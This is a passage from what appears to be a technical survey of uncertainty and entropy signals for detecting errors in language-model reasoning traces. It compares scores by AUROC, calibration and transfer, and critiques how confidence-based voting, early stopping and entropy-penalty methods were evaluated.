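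The sum and mean of the tokens' negative log-probabilities can move in opposite directions when a model adds predictable tokens. Suppose an answer has four tokens, each with a negative log-probability of 0.5, so the sum is 2 and the mean is 0.5. Adding 1,000 predictable tokens at 0.001 each raises the sum to 3 and lowers the mean to about 0.003, although the model's answer has not changed.

Predictable extra text lowers a trace's mean entropy, which would make a long wrong trace harder to detect. This makes it less likely that mean entropy detects errors merely because wrong traces are long. Unpredictable extra text, however, would raise the mean. Tests with counting sequences cover only one kind of padding, and real traces also grow through new attempts and checks.

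The experiment would be too easy for EDIS, which might hardly move because a counting sequence has very few large rises in entropy.

The hidden-state part of U-Lens changed modestly and then levelled off. To calculate it, Braun and colleagues start with published lists of words that express doubt, such as "dubious", and certainty, such as "doubtless". They estimate how a small change at the layer they examine affects the final hidden state on average, rather than using the logit lens, and use this estimate to find directions that favour words of doubt over words of certainty. They then measure how closely the hidden state aligns with these directions at a single position, the marker that ends the reasoning, so they don't need to sum or average over positions.

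The full U-Lens score multiplies this measurement by the mean entropy of the reasoning. Padding lowers one of these two factors, so it would lower the full score too. The experiment covers only one model and short questions whose answers never change, so it tests how stable a score is but not whether the score can still detect mistakes in a padded trace.

### New tasks and harder problems

Althoubi compared the AUROC of several scores on MATH-500 with their AUROC on the other four benchmarks together.

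| Score | Change in AUROC on the other benchmarks | Configurations in which it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length | −0.220 to −0.079 | 8 of 8 |
| Agreement between eight samples | −0.167 to +0.007 | 7 of 8 |
| Probe | −0.211 to +0.152 | 6 of 8 |
| Log-probability | −0.013 to +0.146 | 1 of 8 |

Althoubi says length transfers least well of these scores, but much of its drop on other benchmarks may come from the change in answer format rather than new subject matter. Length reached its highest AUROC, 0.965, on AMC, one of those benchmarks, but did much worse on two multiple-choice sets.

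Multiple choice lowers the best possible AUROC because no score can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Suppose a model has accuracy $a$, guessing would succeed with probability $c$, and the model either knows an answer or guesses at random. The share of answers it knows is $K$, and the highest AUROC it can be expected to reach follows from that:

$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c} \qquad \text{ceiling} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

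Gemma 3 12B got 38.6 per cent of its valid answers right on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question. If it picked at random whenever it couldn't work out the answer, it worked out only about 18 per cent of the answers, and more than half of its right answers were right by chance. Even a signal that perfectly separated the worked-out answers from the random picks would then predict errors with an AUROC of only 0.735. Agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.605, which is less poor compared with that ceiling than with 1.

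Entropy at the answer tokens did not predict errors consistently, even across two open-ended mathematics benchmarks. For Olmo 3 32B, its AUROC was 0.803 on AIME but 0.389 on MATH-500, so a rule that is useful on AIME would be misleading on MATH-500. Answer entropy was far more consistent, with an average AUROC of 0.828 to 0.879 across the five benchmarks.

Trained detectors also lose accuracy on new tasks. Braun and colleagues trained four types of probe on 256 labelled responses from one benchmark and tested them on the others. For the linear probe and two small neural networks, the average AUROC was 0.754 to 0.818 on the training benchmark but only 0.597 to 0.691 on the rest. For the simplest probe, which uses only the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong responses, AUROC fell by no more than 0.041. A flexible probe may learn features of one benchmark that have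 little to do with errors in general.

Althoubi notes that, in work by Devic and colleagues, length was also less informative on subsets of harder problems. *Performative Thinking?* studies how length relates to difficulty in small transformers trained on the steps a search algorithm takes to solve mazes. The number of steps gives an exact measure of each maze's difficulty. The models often wrote excessively long traces even for trivial mazes, and trace length was only loosely related to difficulty on mazes unlike those in training.

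There is little evidence from code, law and agent tasks. Thoria and colleagues included programming problems in their tests of entropy features. MMLU-Pro includes law questions, but Althoubi and Braun and colleagues report results only for the whole benchmark, and exam questions are very different from contract review. For agents, Khan and Khan's small feasibility study used hidden states instead of entropy. None of these studies shows how an entropy score performs on a long legal document or a task with many tool calls.

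### Changing the model or its reasoning mode

A detector can rank a new model's answers well and still give misleading probabilities. Althoubi trained a six-score classifier on one model family and applied it to another. In five of the six combinations, the AUROC was between 0.806 and 0.864. But the classifier trained on Gemma and applied to Olmo had an average calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual accuracy, of 0.343, compared with 0.097 for the version trained on Olmo. A threshold such as "review everything below 80 per cent confidence" would need resetting, even though the classifier kept most of its ability to rank answers.

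Switching reasoning on or off in the same Qwen model is a cleaner test, because the weights stay the same. Althoubi used it to ask whether wrong answers agree more when the model reasons. If $n$ responses to a problem are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the answer $a$, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong responses agree is:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, five wrong answers of 2, 2, 2, 5 and 7 give a value of 6/20, or 0.3. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the average was 0.509 with reasoning and 0.379 without it. The average was higher with reasoning in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark, and in all nine usable comparisons limited to problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. Several of the individual differences could be due to chance, but their consistent direction is harder to attribute to chance.

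Agreement is therefore a slightly weaker warning when the model reasons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, agreement's AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other benchmarks. An AUROC of 0.918 means that agreement still identifies most of the concentrated errors, although the paper's title says that self-consistency "never notices" them. Adding the other five scores to agreement did not help, changing the average AUROC by −0.0003 on benchmarks not used for training. Confidence-weighted voting did not significantly outperform an ordinary majority vote in any of 280 tests.

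In the six-score classifier for the 8-billion-parameter model, the weight on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 without reasoning and −0.176 with it. Althoubi interprets this reversal to mean that confident answers were more often wrong in reasoning mode. But when scores overlap, a score's weight doesn't reliably show how that score relates to errors on its own. This weight could be negative even if confident answers are more often right overall. The AUROC of log-probability alone in each mode would be better evidence for a reversal.

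### From AUROC to useful warnings

Consider a detector that catches 70 per cent of wrong answers and also flags 25 per cent of right ones. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.80, close to the best results for EDIS and uncertainty trace profiles. If $p$ is the share of answers that are wrong, its precision is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.70\,p}{0.70\,p + 0.25\,(1-p)}$$

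If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the detector flags 35 of them along with about 238 right answers, so about 13 per cent of its warnings are correct. If 400 are wrong, it flags 280 of them along with 150 right answers, and about 65 per cent of its warnings are correct.

| Answers that are wrong | Warnings that are correct | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 13% | 2% |
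| 20% | 41% | 9% |
| 40% | 65% | 21% |

The last column matters when a user plans to trust every answer the detector does not flag. At an error rate of 40 per cent, more than one in five unflagged answers would be wrong. At 5 per cent, few unflagged answers would be wrong, but a reviewer would have to check about eight flagged answers to find one error.

One model can make few errors on one benchmark and many on another. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B got 4.3 per cent of its MATH-500 responses wrong and 37.2 per cent of its GPQA Diamond responses. The same detector would have a precision of about 11 per cent on MATH-500 and 62 per cent on GPQA Diamond, even if its AUROC did not change.

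The problem is harder with better models because their errors are rarer. If a model gets 5 per cent of answers wrong and a detector catches 70 per cent of those errors, it can flag only 3.7 per cent of right answers if half of its warnings are to be correct. With the same bell curves, that would require an AUROC of about 0.95.

### The signals compared

The results in this table come from different models, problems and measures, so readers can't use them to rank the signals. "Text" means that the method needs only the written output, although providers of closed models may hide the reasoning.

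| Signal | Access needed | Best reported result | Length controlled? | Domains tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length (Althoubi) | Token count | AUROC 0.965 on AMC | It is the length score | Mathematics, science, general knowledge |
| Agreement between samples (Althoubi) | Text of eight responses | AUROC 0.956 on MATH-500 | No | Mathematics, science, general knowledge |
| Mean token entropy (Braun and colleagues) | Token probabilities | Average AUROC 0.673, or about 0.66 at similar lengths | Yes | Mathematics, science, general knowledge |
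| Uncertainty in the final text (Zhao, Yang and colleagues) | Probabilities of the written tokens | AUROC 0.778 | Scatter plots only | Reasoning problems |
| Uncertainty trace profile (Grünefeld and colleagues) | Token probabilities and model weights | AUROC 0.807 | No | Grade-school mathematics, logic |
| EDIS | Token probabilities | AUROC 0.804 | No | Mathematics |
| Early-token features (committed failure) | Top token probabilities | PR-AUC 0.430 from 256 tokens, 0.374 from the whole trace | Only by removing text after the answer | Mathematics, science, code |
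| Steadily falling answer entropy | Five short continuations per step | 68.8% accuracy, against 46.8% for other traces | Partly, by number of steps | Mathematics |
| Deep-thinking ratio | Hidden states at every layer | Average correlation with accuracy of 0.687 over groups of responses | Compared with length only | Mathematics, science |
| StALT | Hidden states at every layer | Still predicted correctness among responses of similar length | Yes, for one model and benchmark | Mathematics, science, general knowledge |
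| Trained probe (Braun and colleagues) | Hidden states and labelled answers | Average AUROC 0.818 on the training benchmark, 0.597 on others | Yes | Mathematics, science, general knowledge |
| U-Lens (Braun and colleagues) | Hidden states and token probabilities | Average AUROC 0.711, or about 0.69 at similar lengths | Yes | Mathematics, science, general knowledge |

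## Stopping, selecting and branching on the signals

A signal too unreliable for rejecting answers can still help a system decide where to use computation. While a model is writing, the system can end the reasoning and request an answer, drop the trace and rely on other traces, try several continuations, or let the model think longer. These actions succeed if they raise accuracy for the same number of tokens, or keep accuracy equal with fewer. The improvement comes from the signal only if the same action works less well when taken at random points or after a fixed length.

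### Filtering votes by confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced DeepConf, which uses confidence to decide which sampled traces can vote on the answer. They calculate confidence at position $i$ from the $k$ most likely tokens:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln P_i(j)$$

High values mean confidence, despite the minus sign. When one token has nearly all the probability, the others on the list have very little, and their large negative logarithms dominate the average. For the four-token distributions used earlier, confidence is 3.46 when the top token has 97 per cent of the probability and 1.51 when the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

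If the traces are already complete, DeepConf works as follows:

1. It averages token confidence over a sliding group of tokens, usually the latest 2,048.
2. It scores each trace by its least confident group, by the average of its lowest 10 per cent of groups, or by its last 2,048 tokens.
3. It keeps the 10 or 90 per cent of traces with the highest scores.
4. It takes a vote in which each answer counts in proportion to its trace's score.

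The online version of DeepConf saves tokens by ending weak traces early. The model first writes 16 complete traces, and DeepConf uses their lowest-group scores to set a threshold. The top 10 per cent of these traces would pass in the strict setting, DeepConf-low, and the top 90 per cent in the lenient one, DeepConf-high. Each new trace ends as soon as its current group's score falls below the threshold. Sampling stops when one answer has 95 per cent of the weighted vote, or after 512 traces.

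The table compares accuracy with that of an ordinary vote over 512 traces. The figures in brackets show the change in tokens.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary vote | DeepConf-high | DeepConf-low |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 86.7% (−59%) | 92.5% (−78%) |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 70.0% (−24%) | 77.6% (−64%) |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.2% (−34%) | 80.2% (−53%) |
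| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.0% (−56%) | 97.9% (−85%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 93.0% (−32%) | 92.0% (−76%) |

Much of the token saving comes from the 95 per cent agreement rule. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, DeepConf-high used 56 per cent fewer tokens than the ordinary vote with the rule, but only about 3 per cent fewer without it. DeepConf-low used 67 per cent fewer with the rule and 30 per cent fewer without it. An ordinary vote could also stop once the answers agree, without any token probabilities, so a vote that always uses 512 traces is an easy baseline to beat. Ending weak traces mattered more for DeepSeek-8B, where it saved 57 per cent of tokens on AIME 2024 by itself.

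With complete traces, the best-known result is 99.9 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, compared with 97.0 for the ordinary vote. The average gain across 23 combinations of model and benchmark was much smaller, from 83.0 per cent with the ordinary vote to 84.5 when only the 10 per cent of traces with the most confident endings were kept. Weighting all the traces by the same confidence score gave 83.2, so nearly all the benefit came from filtering. This fits Althoubi's finding that confidence-weighted voting rarely helps.

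Filtering by confidence in the first tenth of each trace lowered the average to 81.9 per cent. Fu and colleagues suggest that early tokens mostly restate the problem and explore plans. Think@n also selects traces from their opening tokens, but it uses settling depth instead of confidence.

Random selection does not explain DeepConf's gains with complete traces. Fu and colleagues tested ordinary votes of many sizes, and an ordinary vote over 50 traces is in effect a vote over a random subset of the 512. Keeping the top tenth of traces by lowest-group confidence beat the best ordinary vote in 12 of 20 settings, by up to 9.4 points. It did worse in the other eight, by up to 4.7 points, and the average gain was 1.2 points. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems on which the most confident traces agree on a wrong answer.

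A more serious concern is that the lowest-group score, like maximum entropy, tends to look worse as a trace grows. A vote over the shortest tenth of the traces would show how much of the gain length explains, but the published comparisons do not include one.

### DeepConf in later comparisons

Later studies disagree about how much DeepConf helps. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that, with 128 traces per question, DeepConf-style scores hardly changed the result of an ordinary vote unless the filter removed 90 per cent of the traces. That filter leaves about 13 traces in the vote, compared with 51 in the original DeepConf experiments.

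*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) is more favourable to DeepConf. The paper's method, which uses changes in confidence along the trace, beat an ordinary vote by 5.4 per cent and DeepConf's strictly filtered tail score by 1.7 per cent. If both figures are percentage points, DeepConf beat the ordinary vote by about 3.7 points, which is more than the average gain its developers reported.

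The best share of traces to keep also varies. *Believe Your Model* (2026) fitted the cut-off to the distribution of confidence scores instead of always keeping the top half. Accuracy rose from 74.75 to 76.64 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but only from 75.22 to 75.79 for Qwen3-32B.

Gains were small for agents that carry out tasks on websites. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), the best version of DeepConf completed 43.8 per cent of the tasks in WebArena-Lite, compared with 43.2 per cent for an ordinary vote. On another benchmark, DeepConf reached at most 24.7 per cent, compared with 27.4 per cent when a model was used to choose among the proposed actions.

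Filtering may also become less useful as reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike. *Adapter Thickets* (2026) tested a related filter that ranks responses by mean log-probability. The filter raised voting accuracy by about 0.5 points for the untrained base model, but by only 0.01 points for a single model after the full training run. If nearly all the responses agree on a wrong answer, removing the least confident ones does not change the result.

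### Stopping when entropy is low

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, use confidence to decide whether a model needs to keep thinking. The model makes a first attempt of up to 8,192 tokens. If the attempt's mean token entropy is below a threshold, the system returns the answer. Otherwise the model refines the attempt in three more steps, each with the same token limit.

The simplest threshold is the mean entropy of first attempts that gave right answers, estimated from five to ten labelled examples. It ranged from about 0.17 nats for Qwen3-30B on AIME 2024 to 0.60 for GPT-OSS-20B on GPQA Diamond, so it has to be calibrated for each model and benchmark. Other versions also use the spread of the entropies and the gap between right and wrong answers.

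Reported token savings were 27 to 51 per cent, with no loss of accuracy in the main results. However, each AIME exam has 30 problems and all six savings figures for AIME are multiples of 1/30, so these figures seem to be shares of problems on which the model stopped early, not of tokens saved. If every step used the same number of tokens, stopping after the first of four steps would save three quarters of the tokens for that problem. A reported saving of 36.7 per cent would then be an actual saving of about 27.5 per cent.

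The accuracy of the early answers is also uncertain. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-OSS-20B answered 94 per cent of the questions below the threshold correctly, but Sharma and Chopra describe this as accuracy after all four steps, and a user of the early-stopping system would receive the first answer. In a separate test limited to the first step, only about 80 per cent of the early-stopped answers were right, and the rest were confident errors.

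Stopping at random would often reduce accuracy only slightly in these experiments, because the extra steps improved it so little. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 62 per cent after one step to 65.2 per cent after four, so stopping on a random 38 per cent of questions would lose about 1.2 points on average. For Qwen3-30B, the extra steps added 13.7 points, and stopping on a random half of the questions would lose about seven. The Qwen3-30B experiment is a much better test of the signal, but Sharma and Chopra don't report a random control or one based on the length of the first attempt.

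They argue that useful entropy differences emerge from advanced post-training, because Llama 3.3 70B showed almost no difference in entropy between right and wrong answers on GPQA Diamond. That conclusion is too broad to draw from one model and one benchmark, and Grünefeld and colleagues detected errors in Llama 3.1 from token uncertainty.

### Stopping when the trace wanders

High entropy can also be a reason to stop. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* proposes ending the reasoning when uncertain words such as "wait" and "but" become unusually frequent. Its March 2026 version analysed 45.9 million tokens from distilled Qwen models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. The 60 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total, so mean entropy can serve as a rough count of the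 uncertain ones.

The monitor compares the mean entropy of the last 512 tokens with the mean over the trace so far:

$$\text{RPDI}_i = \frac{\frac{1}{512}\sum_{t=i-511}^{i} H_t}{\frac{1}{i}\sum_{t=1}^{i} H_t}$$

The system checks whether this ratio exceeds 2 at boundaries between units of reasoning. If so, it inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model writes its answer.

The same rise in entropy triggers the monitor more easily in a long trace. The recent tokens also count towards the overall mean, so the ratio cannot exceed $i/512$, and the monitor cannot act in the first 1,024 tokens. To trigger it at token 2,048, recent entropy must be more than three times the earlier mean, but by token 10,000 about 2.1 times is enough.

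Accuracy rose for all eight models tested, by 1.8 to 7.9 percentage points. The distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model improved the most, from 67.6 to 75.5 per cent. The models used only 1 to 8 per cent fewer tokens, so the main benefit was higher accuracy.

Part of the gain may come from models answering before they reach the token limit, which was 16,384 for most of them. Without the monitor, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 13,386 tokens on GPQA Diamond and scored 6.1 per cent, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so many of its responses must have contained no usable answer. The two Qwen3 models, whose limit was twice as high, gained only about two points each.

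A much cruder trigger, with a window of one token instead of 512, still raised the 32-billion-parameter model to 71.7 per cent, about half the gain from the 512-token window. Some of the comparison methods skipped or sharply shortened the reasoning, but none stopped it at random or at the same average length as the monitor.

### Penalizing late spikes

In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim to train models to avoid unnecessary late reasoning. They first divided finished traces from the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at high-entropy points, removed the last segments and had the model answer from what remained. Removing one segment cut reasoning tokens by 26.8 per cent and lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 92.8 to 92.6 per cent, a difference of one problem. Removing four cut tokens by 67.4 per cent and lowered accuracy by 8.6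 points.

The model had evidently often found its answer well before the end, so cutting the reasoning at random points might have worked as well. The experiment did not include that control.

Their training method gives high-entropy tokens different treatment depending on where they occur. For each problem, the model writes eight responses, and the shortest correct one sets a reference length $T_{\text{ref}}$. In longer correct responses, the method reduces the reward signal for a token only if it is among the 10 per cent with the highest entropy and comes after that length. The penalty grows with:

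$$\lambda(t) = \ln\left(1 + \frac{t-T_{\text{ref}}}{T_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

If the shortest correct response has 1,000 tokens, this factor is 0.41 at token 1,500 and 0.69 at token 2,000. Earlier high-entropy tokens keep their original signal because they may belong to useful exploration. All tokens in wrong responses also keep their original signal.

On four mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 74.1 to 75.2 per cent while its responses became 47 per cent shorter. Models trained with uniform length penalties lost accuracy, but their training also differed in other ways.

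This work included a random control, in which penalizing the same number of randomly chosen tokens gave 88.5 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 91.7 per cent when the tokens were chosen by entropy. Responses in the random control were also shorter, at 1,734 tokens instead of 2,103, which may explain some of the difference. Among correct responses to the same problem, longer ones had higher mean entropy than the shortest. Entropy can therefore rise with extra work even when the answer is correct, which complicates its use as an error signal.

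### Stop, branch or think longer

These methods respond differently to high entropy. The path-deviation monitor ends the reasoning, GUARD tries several continuations, and Sharma and Chopra let the model reason for longer. Each response can be right under some conditions, because the best action depends on what more computation is likely to achieve.

If a model would be right 60 per cent of the time by answering now and 50 per cent by continuing, it should stop. If the figures were 10 and 50 per cent, it should continue, even if token entropy were the same in both cases.

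Stopping at high entropy makes most sense when the model has probably found an answer and keeps checking it, or when it may run out of tokens. Branching works better when the earlier steps are sound and there is a reliable way to choose between continuations. DeepConf can drop a weak trace with little loss because other traces will supply an answer, but a system with only one trace has no backup.

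Thinking longer is most useful when there is computation left to spend and the model can still correct its work. Sharma and Chopra suggest moving computation from questions the model answers confidently to those it is uncertain about. For example, if 100 model calls are available for 50 questions and the model is confident on 30, those 30 would use one call each, leaving an average of 3.5 calls for each of the other 20. But they acknowledge that entropy does not show whether an uncertain first attempt can become a correct solution.

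### What a gain in accuracy proves

If accuracy improves after an intervention, acting at the chosen points helped, but high entropy may not have caused the errors. In the path-deviation experiments, entropy alone could not have caused them because the models used greedy decoding, where rescaling the logits changes the entropy but not the text. Under sampling, high entropy can contribute to an error, but the outcome also depends on which token the model selects and what follows.

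Testing whether entropy identifies useful points requires taking the same action equally often elsewhere. The studies differ in how far they do this.

| Method | Random control | Control for length |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf | Yes, for filtering complete traces | No |
| Early stopping by Sharma and Chopra | No | No |
| Path-deviation monitor | No | Only against much shorter reasoning |
| Truncation by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues | No | No |
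| Entropy-sparing training | Yes, with random tokens | Yes, against uniform length penalties |
| GUARD | No | No |

Selection by EDIS improved on unselected responses, but it also lacked a length control.

Random interventions can help. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) cuts off unproductive attempts during training, using a signal other than entropy. Even random cuts gave a mild improvement when their frequency was well chosen. *Thinking Seeds* (2026) trains a model by restarting it partway through its own earlier traces. For both models tested, restarting after a fixed share of the trace's length worked better than choosing the restart point by entropy. The entropy rule mostly selected sentence openings such as "So" and "Let", while the length rule could also restart the model in the middle of a calculation.

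Simple length limits are also strong alternatives. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that a limit of 12,000 words improved results on two years of AIME problems, but much lower limits quickly became harmful. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows how to set such a limit from the lengths of earlier traces so that it cuts off no more than a chosen share of comparable new ones.

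Confidence can still provide useful information that length does not. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) started with DEER, a method that stops when the model is confident in a trial answer. Adding a limit of 40 reasoning steps reduced wasted computation on wrong traces, but a rule based on changes in confidence reduced it further at the same accuracy.

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) stores complete traces, picks random positions in them and has the model write eight answers from each. Comparing the answers from positions at similar depths in the same trace would show whether stopping helps at high-entropy points in particular or works as well at nearby points.
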